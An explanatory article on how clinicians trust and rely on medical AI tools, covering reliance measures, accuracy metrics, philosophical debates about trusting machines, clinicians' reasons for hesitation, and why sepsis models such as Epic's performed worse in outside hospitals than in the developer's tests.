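# Trust in medical AI: why clinicians find it hard, and what expertise it takes to evaluate clinical machine learning

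## What does it mean for a clinician to trust an AI tool?

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from the records or images of past patients and applies them to new ones, usually to detect a disease, estimate a risk or suggest a treatment. Doctors, nurses and other clinicians receive its output alongside older kinds of evidence, such as blood tests and specialists' opinions. They usually cannot check that output themselves. The calculation has too many steps for a person to follow, and the facts that would confirm or refute the output, such as a biopsy result or the later course of the illness, often arrive only after the decision.

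Researchers, hospitals and regulators commonly treat clinicians' use of AI tools as a problem of trust, but they use the word in many senses. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (Mertz, Toskovich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies of trust in healthcare AI. Only 15 defined trust, and no two used the same definition.

### Three kinds of tool

Risk models run inside the electronic health record and turn the vital signs, laboratory values and diagnoses that staff have entered into a score. A nurse on a surgical ward might see an alert that a patient has a high risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone at the bedside suspects it. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals have used, is one example.

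Image readers analyse scans and photographs. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised in April 2018, looks for damage to the retina in people with diabetes. Staff at a family practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software returns a referral decision without any physician reading the image. Other image readers only mark a suspicious area or outline the layers of the retina, and a specialist makes the diagnosis.

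Large language models (LLMs) read and write text, and often images, and can answer open-ended questions. A hospital doctor might type in the history of a patient with three weeks of fever, weight loss and a new heart murmur, and ask what the cause could be. The model lists possible diagnoses, with a paragraph of reasons for each. Because the output is prose, its errors can be hard to spot. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, warn that LLMs may omit or invent important details when clinicians use them to write medical notes.

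These tools differ in how well clinicians can check their results. A radiologist can look again at the part of a scan that the software has marked. A family doctor using IDx-DR has a result and a photograph but cannot check one against the other.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a tool will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) adopted this definition for an experiment in which sonographers estimated fetal age from ultrasound images. The paper distinguished trust from reliance, which is a behaviour, the extent to which a tool's output changes the clinician's decision. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. For example, a doctor who distrusts a sepsis alert may still order blood cultures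 because hospital policy requires them. On a busy night, a doctor may also miss an alert they would have trusted.

Trustworthiness concerns whether the tool and the people behind it deserve trust, whatever users feel. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without a medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her because they didn't know she was unqualified. People also make the opposite mistake, for instance when prejudice leads them to doubt a competent professional. A survey that finds high trust in an AI tool therefore measures its users' attitudes, and someone still has to test whether the tool deserves that trust.

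### Measuring reliance

When the clinician's decision is a number, researchers can measure reliance directly. Suppose a sonographer first judges a pregnancy to be 200 days along. The software's estimate is 220 days, and after seeing it she settles on 213. The weight of advice is the distance she moved, divided by the distance she would have moved by adopting the software's estimate outright:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) = (213 − 200) / (220 − 200) = 0.65

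A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 means she split the difference, and 1 means she adopted it. A negative value means she moved away from the advice, and a value above 1 means she overshot it. The ratio means little when the two estimates start out nearly equal, so Nicolson and colleagues excluded cases where the estimates were less than a week apart.

The weight of advice measures how much a clinician relied on the software, but not whether she was right to. To judge that, Nicolson and colleagues compare the software's error with the error in the clinician's own first estimate. Appropriate reliance means following the tool when it is better than one's own judgement and not when it is worse. Suppose the pregnancy was actually at 215 days. The software was 5 days off and the sonographer 15, so she was right to move towards its estimate, and staying at 200 would have been under-reliance.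 If the true figure was 204 days, her own estimate was better, and moving to 213 was over-reliance.

Oddly, this scoring can count the clinician's behaviour as over-reliance even when she ends up slightly nearer the truth. If the true figure was 207 days, for example, her first estimate was 7 days off, the software's was 13 days off and her final answer was 6 days off. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to judge whether she had good reason to change her estimate, which a lucky result doesn't show.

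For yes-or-no decisions, researchers count how often people change their minds. The dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* gave a first answer, saw the AI's advice and then answered again. In the 1,384 cases where the advice was right and the doctor's first answer was wrong, they took the advice 139 times, or 10%. In the 569 cases where the doctor was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their own answer 487 times, or 86%. These doctors seldom changed their minds whether the advice was right or wrong, so much of the 86% probably reflects that habit rather than good judgement.

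### Measures of accuracy

All these categories depend on knowing the right answer, which the clinician at the bedside does not have. She may have the tool's record on earlier patients, most of which can be described with five measures. In the table, the figures for IDx-DR and the Epic Sepsis Model are test results that Hanhart and Zohar cite; the other examples are illustrations.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
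|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | The share of ill patients a tool flags | In its main trial, IDx-DR flagged about 87 of every 100 patients who had the eye disease |
| Specificity | The share of well patients a tool leaves unflagged | In the same trial, it left about 91 of every 100 patients without the disease unflagged |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | The share of a tool's alerts that are correct | If 40 of 200 sepsis alerts concern patients who have sepsis, the PPV is 20% |
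| AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) | The probability that a tool ranks a random ill patient above a random well one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | The Epic Sepsis Model scored 0.63 in an outside test, so the septic patient had the higher score in about 63 of 100 such pairs |
| Calibration | Agreement between predicted risks and the frequencies that occur | Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 go on to develop the condition |

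PPV depends on how common the disease is, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have the eye disease, the IDx-DR figures imply that the software would correctly flag about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 84 of the 900 well patients, so roughly half of its alerts would be correct. If only 20 of 1,000 patients were ill, it would flag 17 of them along with about 91 well patients, and the PPV would fall to 16%. The IDx-DR trial's organisers deliberately recruited extra patients likely to have the disease, so an ordinary clinic will see a lower share of correct alerts than the trial did, and a higher share of correct negative results.

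A model can also have a high AUROC and be poorly calibrated. If a model predicted double each patient's true risk, 10% instead of 5% and 40% instead of 20%, the patients would stay in the same order and the AUROC would not change, but every prediction would be wrong. A doctor who uses a 15% risk threshold to decide on treatment therefore needs good calibration. Even a model that is well calibrated overall may not be for each group of patients. Hanhart and Zohar point out that a model can give a probability of 0.94 while being badly calibrated for a particular subpopulation or type of camera.

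### The dispute over trusting machines

Good figures on all five measures would show that a tool is reliable. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough for trust.

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. The argument starts from two cases. A thief has watched a homeowner leave at 9am and return at 7pm every Monday for a month, and relies on her to do so again while he burgles the house. A man with a chronic illness goes to the GP who has cared for him for 15 years, confident that she will help with his worsening pain. Both men depend on what someone else will do, but it would be strange to say that the thief trusts the homeowner.

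On some accounts of trust, the thief lacks a belief in the other person's goodwill, or at least a belief that she considers his interests because they are his. Other accounts define reliance as predicting that someone will do something, and trust as judging that they have an obligation to do it. Hatherley argues that AI cannot be trusted in either sense. Software has no motives, so it has no goodwill. It cannot have obligations either, since nobody would sensibly blame it for a fatal misdiagnosis; they would hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible. Hatherley therefore prefers "reliable AI" to "trustworthy AI". The concern is that if AI comes to outperform doctors, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will depend on something that cannot care about them.

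The argument depends on the assumption that trust between people sets the standard. Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, objects that at least one philosophical account of trust between agents allows medical AI to be trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi describe a "rational choice" account, on which trusting someone means calculating that they will probably do as intended. Software could meet that test. Critics reply that this account describes only reliance, because it cannot explain why people feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise but merely annoyed when a car will not start.

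*Intentional machines* (Starke and colleagues, 2022) defends talk of trust in AI by attributing intentions to the technology itself. It borrows an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, a Berlin door key that nobody can pull out of the lock without locking the door. The key has no mind, but it makes residents lock up, as its designer intended. On this view, AI systems embody their developers' intentions in a similar way, and users can assess a system's reliability, competence and intentions. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such minimal agency is enough, since a key cannot be held responsible for anything. Their objection seems right about responsibility, but assessing intentions is still useful because an accurate tool can serve the wrong aim. For example, a hospital might set its sepsis alert to spare nurses false alarms, while a doctor who fears missing a case would set it differently.

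Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, are concerned with a narrower matter, namely what entitles a doctor to believe an output that nobody can trace. Explanations do not solve the problem for them. The software that produces an explanation is itself opaque, so the doctor now needs a reason to believe the explanation too. Their answer is "computational reliabilism": a belief is justified if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe its figure if the program has a good record on four indicators:

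- verification and validation, which compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks that its results are not an artefact of how the developers built the model
- its history of successful and unsuccessful use
- the judgement of experts.

The account does not specify how often counts as "most of the time." It also makes reliability depend on where a tool is used. Durán and Jongsma themselves note that Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable in New York and Copenhagen.

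They add that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. Suppose a reliable algorithm detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can believe the algorithm's result, but deciding whether to treat now or wait also requires clinical judgement and a view about which harm is worse.

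In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues (2021) focus on the companies that sell medical AI rather than the software, and write mainly about the public. Trusting a company means accepting that it is free to honour or betray that trust, and they see little reason for people to accept this. Their example is care.data, an English scheme to reuse patients' general-practice records for research and other purposes, which collapsed after the public raised concerns about privacy and commercial use. They want people to be able to rely on companies before trusting them, with regulation, contracts and penalties making companies' behaviour predictable. Trust may follow once companies have earned it. The same reasoning applies to clinicians, who in most cases did not choose the tool and have never met its makers.

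### What turns on the dispute

Part of this disagreement is about words. Hatherley accepts that people may rely on AI, and Durán and Jongsma, who readily speak of trusting it, insist that doctors should not follow it blindly. The choice of words still has practical effects, including on who gets blamed. Durán and Pozzi report the computer scientist Joanna Bryson's argument that companies could use talk of trustworthy machines to shift responsibility from themselves to their products.

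Hanhart and Zohar adopt a definition of trust in which trusting a medical algorithm means relying on it while relaxing one's monitoring of whatever makes it reliable. If that is what trust means, teaching clinicians to trust an output amounts to teaching them to stop checking it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. Under this definition, it can be described more precisely as a clinician relying on a tool while supervising it, then letting the supervision lapse.

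Their solution is to separate what clinicians trust from what they rely on. Clinicians can trust the developer, the regulator and the hospital that bought the tool, since these can make commitments and answer for breaking them. They should rely on the tool's output for a particular patient rather than trust it, and only as far as validation supports it. Goisauf, Cano Abadía and colleagues reached a similar view in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and the Future of Medical AI*, after a workshop with experts in medicine, law, data science and ethics. In their view, people judge tools by their reliability, while trust depends on the people and institutions around the tools.

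Hanhart and Zohar give the example of a trainee eye doctor whose patient is 58 and has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years. IDx-DR returns a negative result. The FDA has authorised the device, the hospital has bought it and the trial has been published, all of which are good reasons to trust the institutions involved. But the photograph is near the lower limit of acceptable quality, and the trial population had more disease than this clinic's patients do. The trainee has to take both facts into account before relying on the result. Hanhart and Zohar also say that no population figure can settle an individual case, which is true, but it is equally true of a blood test and so is not a special objection to AI. Their more useful advice is to ask whether this patient and this image resemble the ones on which the tool did well.

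Raising trust in a poor tool harms patients, and so does leaving a good one unused, so more trust is not a sensible goal in itself. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* defines trust as giving an AI system discretionary power over a specific task. Its experts agreed that only warranted trust, meaning trust that is justified and well grounded, should be promoted.

Starke and Ienca (2022), in *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, sort cases by whether the user trusts or distrusts the system, whether the system deserves trust, and whether the user's reasons are good. Only two of the eight combinations are sound: trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons, and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons. Someone who trusts an excellent tool because it is convenient will come to no harm this time, but the same habit will lead them to trust a bad one. A patient from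 an ethnic minority has good reason to distrust a diagnostic system, for example, if they know that its developers trained it only on data from other populations.

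## Why do clinicians hesitate to trust AI tools?

Some of the reasons clinicians give for hesitating are doubts about a tool's accuracy. They may suspect, for example, that its developers trained it on patients unlike their own. Other reasons are about how the tool affects their work, such as extra clicks, less say over treatment or more exposure to blame. A hospital can address doubts about accuracy with test results, but those won't reduce the number of pop-up windows a nurse has to close.

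### Who the researchers asked

Most of the recent evidence comes from interviews and small surveys, and many participants were imagining a tool rather than describing one they had used. For *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, mostly from intensive care units and emergency departments. Thirty-five of them had never used AI in practice. The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them mock alerts.

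Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 GPs, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians in the English West Midlands about patients with several long-term conditions. The researchers are developing a tool that would compare treatments for such patients. They asked the doctors how they would use it to choose an antidepressant for an invented patient who already takes several medicines. Eighteen of the 20 had little or no experience of AI in healthcare. Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, interviewed 22 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and allied health professionals at eight Jordanian institutions. Some had encountered AI in imaging or health records, while others mainly described what they expected of it.

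*Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage* (Kuang, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 doctors who had all used the tool they discussed. Since January 2025, their public clinic in Singapore has run every chest X-ray through Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which sorts the films into normal and abnormal and marks suspicious areas with a heat map. Radiologists report on "abnormal" films the same day and "normal" ones by the next day, but the doctor can act on a "normal" film at once. These interviews are the best guide to daily use, although they took place at the doctors' own workplace and one of the researchers had overseen the programme.

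### No evidence from one's own patients

A senior cardiologist in Jordan wanted a tool to "prove that it works safely in our patients and in our hospital". One of his colleagues, an infectious disease specialist, pointed out that bacteria in Jordan and the United States resist different antibiotics, so a model trained on American prescribing could recommend the wrong drug. A hospital pharmacist said that tools validated on Western populations often misjudge kidney function in elderly Jordanians, which affects the dose. Another pharmacist said that patients take herbal remedies without mentioning them, so the software cannot check for interactions.

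These are good reasons to doubt the tool, because a hospital could test each one. They are still predictions, since Abu Assab and colleagues did not test any software. The herbal remedies would also mislead a doctor who did not ask about them.

Clinicians also doubt their own hospital's data. An emergency physician at Emory complained of the amount of "garbage" in recorded vital signs, and six of the 20 British participants worried about how staff code diagnoses in GP records. Other information never reaches the model. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) showed 16 HIV clinicians in South Carolina a prototype that displayed each patient's risk of treatment failure. The clinicians said patients' social circumstances were central to their own judgement of risk.

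Accuracy figures measured locally can reassure clinicians. One doctor in Singapore felt safer acting on a "normal" result after a briefing on the software's sensitivity. The team there had lowered the score at which the software flags a film so that it would miss fewer ill patients, and at that setting had measured a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7%. The lower threshold also caused more false alarms, and doctors complained that the software "overcalled" abnormalities.

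The clinic's records partly support that complaint. Between 8 May and 18 July 2025, the software labelled 410 of 587 films (70%) abnormal. If it was as accurate as it had been in the test, about 64% of the films must have been truly abnormal. That would be surprising in primary care, where many chest X-rays show nothing important. Either these patients were sicker than expected or the software was raising more false alarms than it had in the test.

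### Opaque outputs

In the Emory survey, 45 of the 57 clinicians (79%) agreed that understanding an AI tool's outputs increases their trust, while 27 (47%) agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues take this gap as a sign that trust depends on transparency, but it cannot show that, because the questions were about different things and a clinician could easily agree with both statements or with neither. The median answer on reliability was the midpoint of the scale, so many of the 53% who didn't agree were undecided rather than convinced that AI is unreliable.

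Nine of the 20 British clinicians interviewed said they would have more confidence in a recommendation if the tool explained it, especially if the recommendation was unfamiliar. One GP wanted to see how the tool had weighed the risks of each drug for Janet, so that he could check the trade-off and discuss it with her. Taking the antidepressant sertraline with her aspirin could cause bleeding, while another drug might cause weight gain or higher blood pressure.

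In Jordan, 17 of the 22 participants feared that AI would sound certain when it was wrong. A consultant surgeon said that a junior doctor's mistake usually shows in a question they forgot to ask or in an uncertain tone of voice. An AI tool's wrong answer may carry no such sign, and a junior doctor may not feel able to question it.

Opacity is a weaker reason for doubt than a known fault, because it does not make an output more likely to be wrong. It does remove one way of checking the output, but clinicians who have another way seem to mind less. Khumalo and Alaqra (2026), in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI*, interviewed 18 cancer-care professionals and one developer of medical AI, and found that they did not regard lack of explanation as a major obstacle when the tool reads images. A specialist can look at the image again. The Singapore doctors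 could also do this, but those who were less sure of their own X-ray reading preferred to wait for the radiologist. Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors is a separate question.

### Alerts that add work

Sixteen of the 20 British participants said that an AI tool must be quick and work inside the existing record system, or nobody would use it. At Emory, 91% of respondents rated it important that a tool not disrupt their workflow, slightly more than the 88% who said the same of good patient outcomes. Ten of the 11 interviewees preferred an alert that let them opt in to the recommendation over one that made them opt out. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two versions also differed in wording and everyone saw the pairs of alerts in the same order.

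Extra work mostly makes clinicians dislike a tool rather than distrust it, since accurate software can still take more time than it saves. One doctor in Singapore ordered about two chest X-rays among the 40-odd patients he saw each day, so even software that read X-rays perfectly would have made little difference to him. False alarms waste time too, but they are also evidence about the tool. A nurse who has dealt with 50 alerts and found five of them correct has learned something about the tool's positive predictive value.

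### Loss of autonomy

Sixteen of the British participants also insisted that an experienced clinician and an informed patient must oversee any decision. One GP dreaded becoming "a servant of an AI". All 20 worried about how such tools would affect their relationship with patients, and half believed experienced clinicians pick up cues that software would miss, such as a depressed patient sounding brighter on the phone.

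Six doctors' organisations, including the American Medical Association, have objected to claims that AI is smarter than physicians. They issued a joint statement, *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (American College of Physicians, 2026), on 1 October 2026, the day after the US health secretary praised AI second opinions. *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed* (Littrell, 2026) reports that they said such claims diminish physicians' expertise.

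These complaints combine doubts about the tool's decisions with dislike of how it changes doctors' work. One way to separate them is to imagine a trial showing that the tool makes better decisions than its users. Doctors who objected because the tool lacked information about the patient would have to reconsider, but those who objected to losing authority or closeness with patients would not. Their objection may be reasonable, since patients value those things too.

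Clinicians also want more control when the patient is sicker. At Emory, 75% would trust AI for a stable patient on the ward, but only 47% for a patient who was deteriorating and 44% for one who was critically ill. A mistake does more harm in a sicker patient and leaves less time to correct it, so the lower trust need not mean that clinicians think AI is less accurate for these patients. But when five of the interviewees worked through a case of septic shock, they had little use for AI in routine steps such as the first fluids, and were more open to it for harder decisions such as which drug should support the blood pressure. Clinicians may therefore want help most when they are unsure what to do, though five people are too few to settle the matter.

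### Fear of blame

A psychiatrist in Jordan said the law there did not settle who would be liable if he followed an AI recommendation and the patient came to harm, so each such decision felt like "standing on sand". The cardiologist thought people would ask why he had ignored the software if he overrode it and the patient did badly, but that he would still be responsible if he followed it and it was wrong.

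Doctors elsewhere worried less about being held responsible. Only three of the 20 British participants worried about the legal consequences of not following a recommendation, and two thought AI could help them in a dispute by documenting the reasons for a decision. In Singapore, doctors felt protected because a radiologist still reads every film. One said that without the radiologist, "100 percent of the responsibility" would fall on the family doctor.

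A doctor can believe that an AI tool is usually right and still avoid it because nobody has said who is responsible when it is wrong. This fear of blame is rational, but it is not evidence that the tool is inaccurate. If the radiologists stopped checking the Singapore software, it would be just as accurate, but its users would be much less willing to act on it.

### Distrust of vendors

Rao, Nwokemodo-Ihejirika and colleagues (2026), in *Attitudes Toward Large Language Models in Health Care*, asked American health professionals and researchers who should regulate LLMs, letting them choose more than one answer. Of the respondents, 65% chose professional associations and 29% chose technology companies. Two thirds had no confidence in existing oversight. The survey ran in January and February 2025, and only 335 of the 22,918 people invited completed it. The respondents came from the mailing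 list of a hospital innovation centre, so they are probably more interested in new technology than most clinicians.

The answers also measure distrust only indirectly, because a person can think a company is honest and still not want it to regulate itself. The interviews suggest why clinicians are wary of vendors. One British GP said he would be comfortable only if the technology company accepted liability for its tool's mistakes. A doctor in Singapore wanted testing by "an independent body outside the organization" and continuing audits. Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees raised concerns about vendors' stability, which matters to a hospital that will depend on one company for updates and repairs.

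Clinicians who distrust a vendor have reason to doubt the evidence for its tool, particularly when the vendor produced most of that evidence. Independent testing removes much of this problem, but few clinicians can do it themselves, and many rely on their employer instead. "I cannot independently evaluate an algorithm," said a senior oncology nurse in Jordan, who would trust a tool if her hospital had verified it. Doctors in Singapore likewise took their institution's backing as a sign of quality, and many assumed that the tool had been rigorously validated. It had been, but the same assumption would mislead staff at a hospital that had accepted the vendor's figures without checking them.

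### What clinicians do

Many clinicians use AI or consider using it despite their concerns. In Rao and colleagues' survey, 330 of the 335 respondents had at least one concern about LLMs, most often errors in decision-making, yet 63% were using an LLM or considering it. Of the 22 Emory clinicians who had used AI, 17 were confident or moderately confident in its recommendations and 12 named lack of trust as a barrier to adoption, so at least seven gave both answers. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, November 2026) reports a survey in which patients were more comfortable than doctors with AI-driven decisions, provided that humans kept oversight.

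This wariness may not affect clinicians' decisions. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study of internal medicine faculty, published in October. The doctors rated AI-generated advice as highly as a human specialist's, and followed recommendations at nearly identical rates whichever source they believed the advice came from. By contrast, eight of the 11 Emory interviewees had preferred an alert that did not mention AI. Similar adoption rates do not mean that the doctors were right to follow the advice.

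Unlike the dermatologists described earlier, who seldom changed their minds, the clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, also from October 2026, often did. They diagnosed ear images before and after seeing an AI recommendation. Their first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of 1,300 assessments, and they switched to its answer in 395 of those (79%). Professors switched less often (66%) than senior residents (84%). The final diagnosis was correct in 96% of the cases where they switched. Results differ too much between the two studies for a single figure to describe how far doctors follow AI.

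Records from ordinary practice are harder to interpret. The review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* cites data from 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians saw a list of possible diagnoses from an AI tool. They chose a diagnosis from the list in 84% of visits and the top-ranked diagnosis in 61%. Nobody recorded what they would have chosen without the list, so the figures show how often clinicians agreed with the tool but not whether they relied on it.

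Clinicians can distrust AI and still follow it for several reasons. Surveys ask about AI in general, but a doctor at work judges a specific piece of advice, and most advice is unsurprising. Eleven of the 20 British participants said they would be comfortable trusting a tool that suggested a familiar course of action. Doctors may also follow a tool they would not trust on its own because someone else will check the result, as the radiologists do in Singapore. Others have no better help available. A second-year emergency doctor in Jordan compared AI to "a silent supervisor" that might catch a diagnosis he had missed.

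The experiments also leave out much of what clinicians dislike about AI tools, such as the risk of being sued and the extra clicks in the middle of a shift. In a hospital, those dislikes can keep a doctor from opening the tool at all. Four in five of the Emory clinicians agreed that over-reliance on AI poses risks, but such wariness may offer little protection once the advice is on the screen. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Lahore in which doctors with access to flawed AI advice reasoned worse than those with accurate advice, even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers.

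## Why can a tool that tested well fail in another hospital?

A tool with excellent test results can still give flawed advice. Developers usually test a model on past patients' records, comparing its scores with what happened to those patients. The results may be accurate for that group but a poor guide to how the tool will perform elsewhere.

### How test results mislead

A sepsis model trained on records from a few hospitals may learn from patients who are not typical. Most developers of sepsis models use intensive-care databases, according to *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026), and sepsis can look different in other departments. At the hospital in this study, white-cell counts and creatinine, which doctors routinely use to look for sepsis, did not distinguish septic patients from others in some departments. Lactate,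 a blood marker that rises when tissues are short of oxygen, was the only measurement associated with sepsis in all nine departments.

The company also needs a label, the answer the model learns to predict. Hospital records rarely show for certain who had sepsis, so developers use a substitute, such as the diagnosis on the bill. Testing seldom exposes a bad substitute because the test uses the same label, so a model that predicted billed diagnoses perfectly would get a perfect score even if those diagnoses were often wrong.

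The best-known example dates from 2019, when Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues audited an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers wanted to find the people with the greatest health needs and used healthcare costs as the label. Costs rise with illness, but they also depend on whether people can get care. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The algorithm predicted costs well, so testing it against costs would have revealed little wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites the audit as a case of a badly specified label.

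During training, a model can pick up coincidences. If most of the septic patients in a small sample happened to arrive on a Tuesday, the model might treat Tuesday as a warning sign. This is called overfitting, and developers guard against it by testing the model on patients left out of training. This precaution fails if there is data leakage, which means the model has information it would not have in real use. For example, if one patient's three admissions are split between the training and test records, the model is tested on a patient it was trained on. Leakage also occurs when a record includes information from after the prediction would be made, such as antibiotics that a doctor ordered because she already suspected sepsis.

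Shortcut learning is harder to catch. The model relies on something that accompanies the disease in its data instead of on signs of the disease. For example, a hospital might X-ray its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine and everyone else in the radiology department. A model trained there to find pneumonia could do well just by recognising images from the portable machine. Testing it on other patients from the same hospital would not reveal the problem, because the pattern holds for them too. The model would fail at a hospital that uses portable machines for everyone.

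Even a sound model can fail because of dataset shift, a difference between the data used to train it and the data it receives in use. The review *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) attributes such differences between hospitals to their patients, practices and data quality. Shift can also happen within one hospital. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses reported getting too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests dataset shift as a possible cause. But many of those patients were very ill, and the paper adds that even accurate alerts can disrupt a hospital short of staff and beds.

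### The Epic Sepsis Model

The alerts that Michigan paused came from the Epic Sepsis Model. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018 after developing it with data from 405,000 patient encounters. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from tests at three sites.

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their hospital. The AUROC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, sensitivity was 33%, specificity 83% and PPV 12%. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021) quoted the study's first author, Andrew Wong, as saying the model fired often but added little to usual care.

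About 6.6% of the hospitalisations involved sepsis. At that rate, 10,000 stays would turn out roughly as follows:

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 219 | 445 | 664 |
| No sepsis | 1,587 | 7,749 | 9,336 |
| Total | 1,806 | 8,194 | 10,000 |

Staff would receive about seven false alerts for every true one, and the model would miss two thirds of the septic patients. An alert would raise a patient's probability of sepsis from 6.6% to 12%, and the absence of an alert would lower it only to 5.4%.

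In a hospital with half as much sepsis, the same sensitivity and specificity would give about 110 true alerts and 1,644 false ones. The PPV would fall to about 6%.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had not done the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms but missed even more cases. The chosen threshold was within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8, and Michigan used it for its real alerts. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUROC, which does not depend on it.

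Epic argued more convincingly that, in real use, the model would probably have caught septic patients whom clinicians were slow to treat. It flagged 183 who had not received antibiotics promptly, but to find them, staff would have had to deal with alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 hospitalisations for each patient.

### Two definitions of sepsis

Much of the gap between the two sets of results came from how each side labeled sepsis. When Epic developed the model, it counted patients as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis, and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). They also used diagnosis codes, but only for patients who had abnormal measurements as well.

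Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing records don't reliably show who had sepsis. Timing is a bigger problem. In *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, told Malcom that Epic had in effect built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. He did not think Epic's analysis was wrong. Epic had measured how well the model predicted which patients doctors would treat and bill for sepsis, while the researchers had measured how well it predicted which patients would meet clinical criteria. A nurse who wants an early warning needs to know which patients will meet those criteria.

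Epic has since changed its label to Sepsis-3, a 2016 international consensus definition that requires signs of organ dysfunction around the time a clinician suspects infection. A company spokesperson quoted in the AI Incident Database said this definition did not exist when Epic developed the first model.

The definition of sepsis can change the results even when the model and the patients stay the same, so a vendor could truthfully quote any of several figures. For *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's newer model silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, which counted 5,832 encounters as sepsis; 0.94 under a definition based on Medicare's quality measure, which counted 2,366; and 0.85 under a CDC definition, which counted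 3,881.

### A model that detected doctors' suspicions

The first Epic model is also a documented case of shortcut learning. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. In 85% of the septic cases, a clinician had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The researchers therefore calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

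| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order for blood cultures, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the last restriction, the model did slightly worse than chance. Its PPV was 5%, about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so picking patients at random would have worked about as well.

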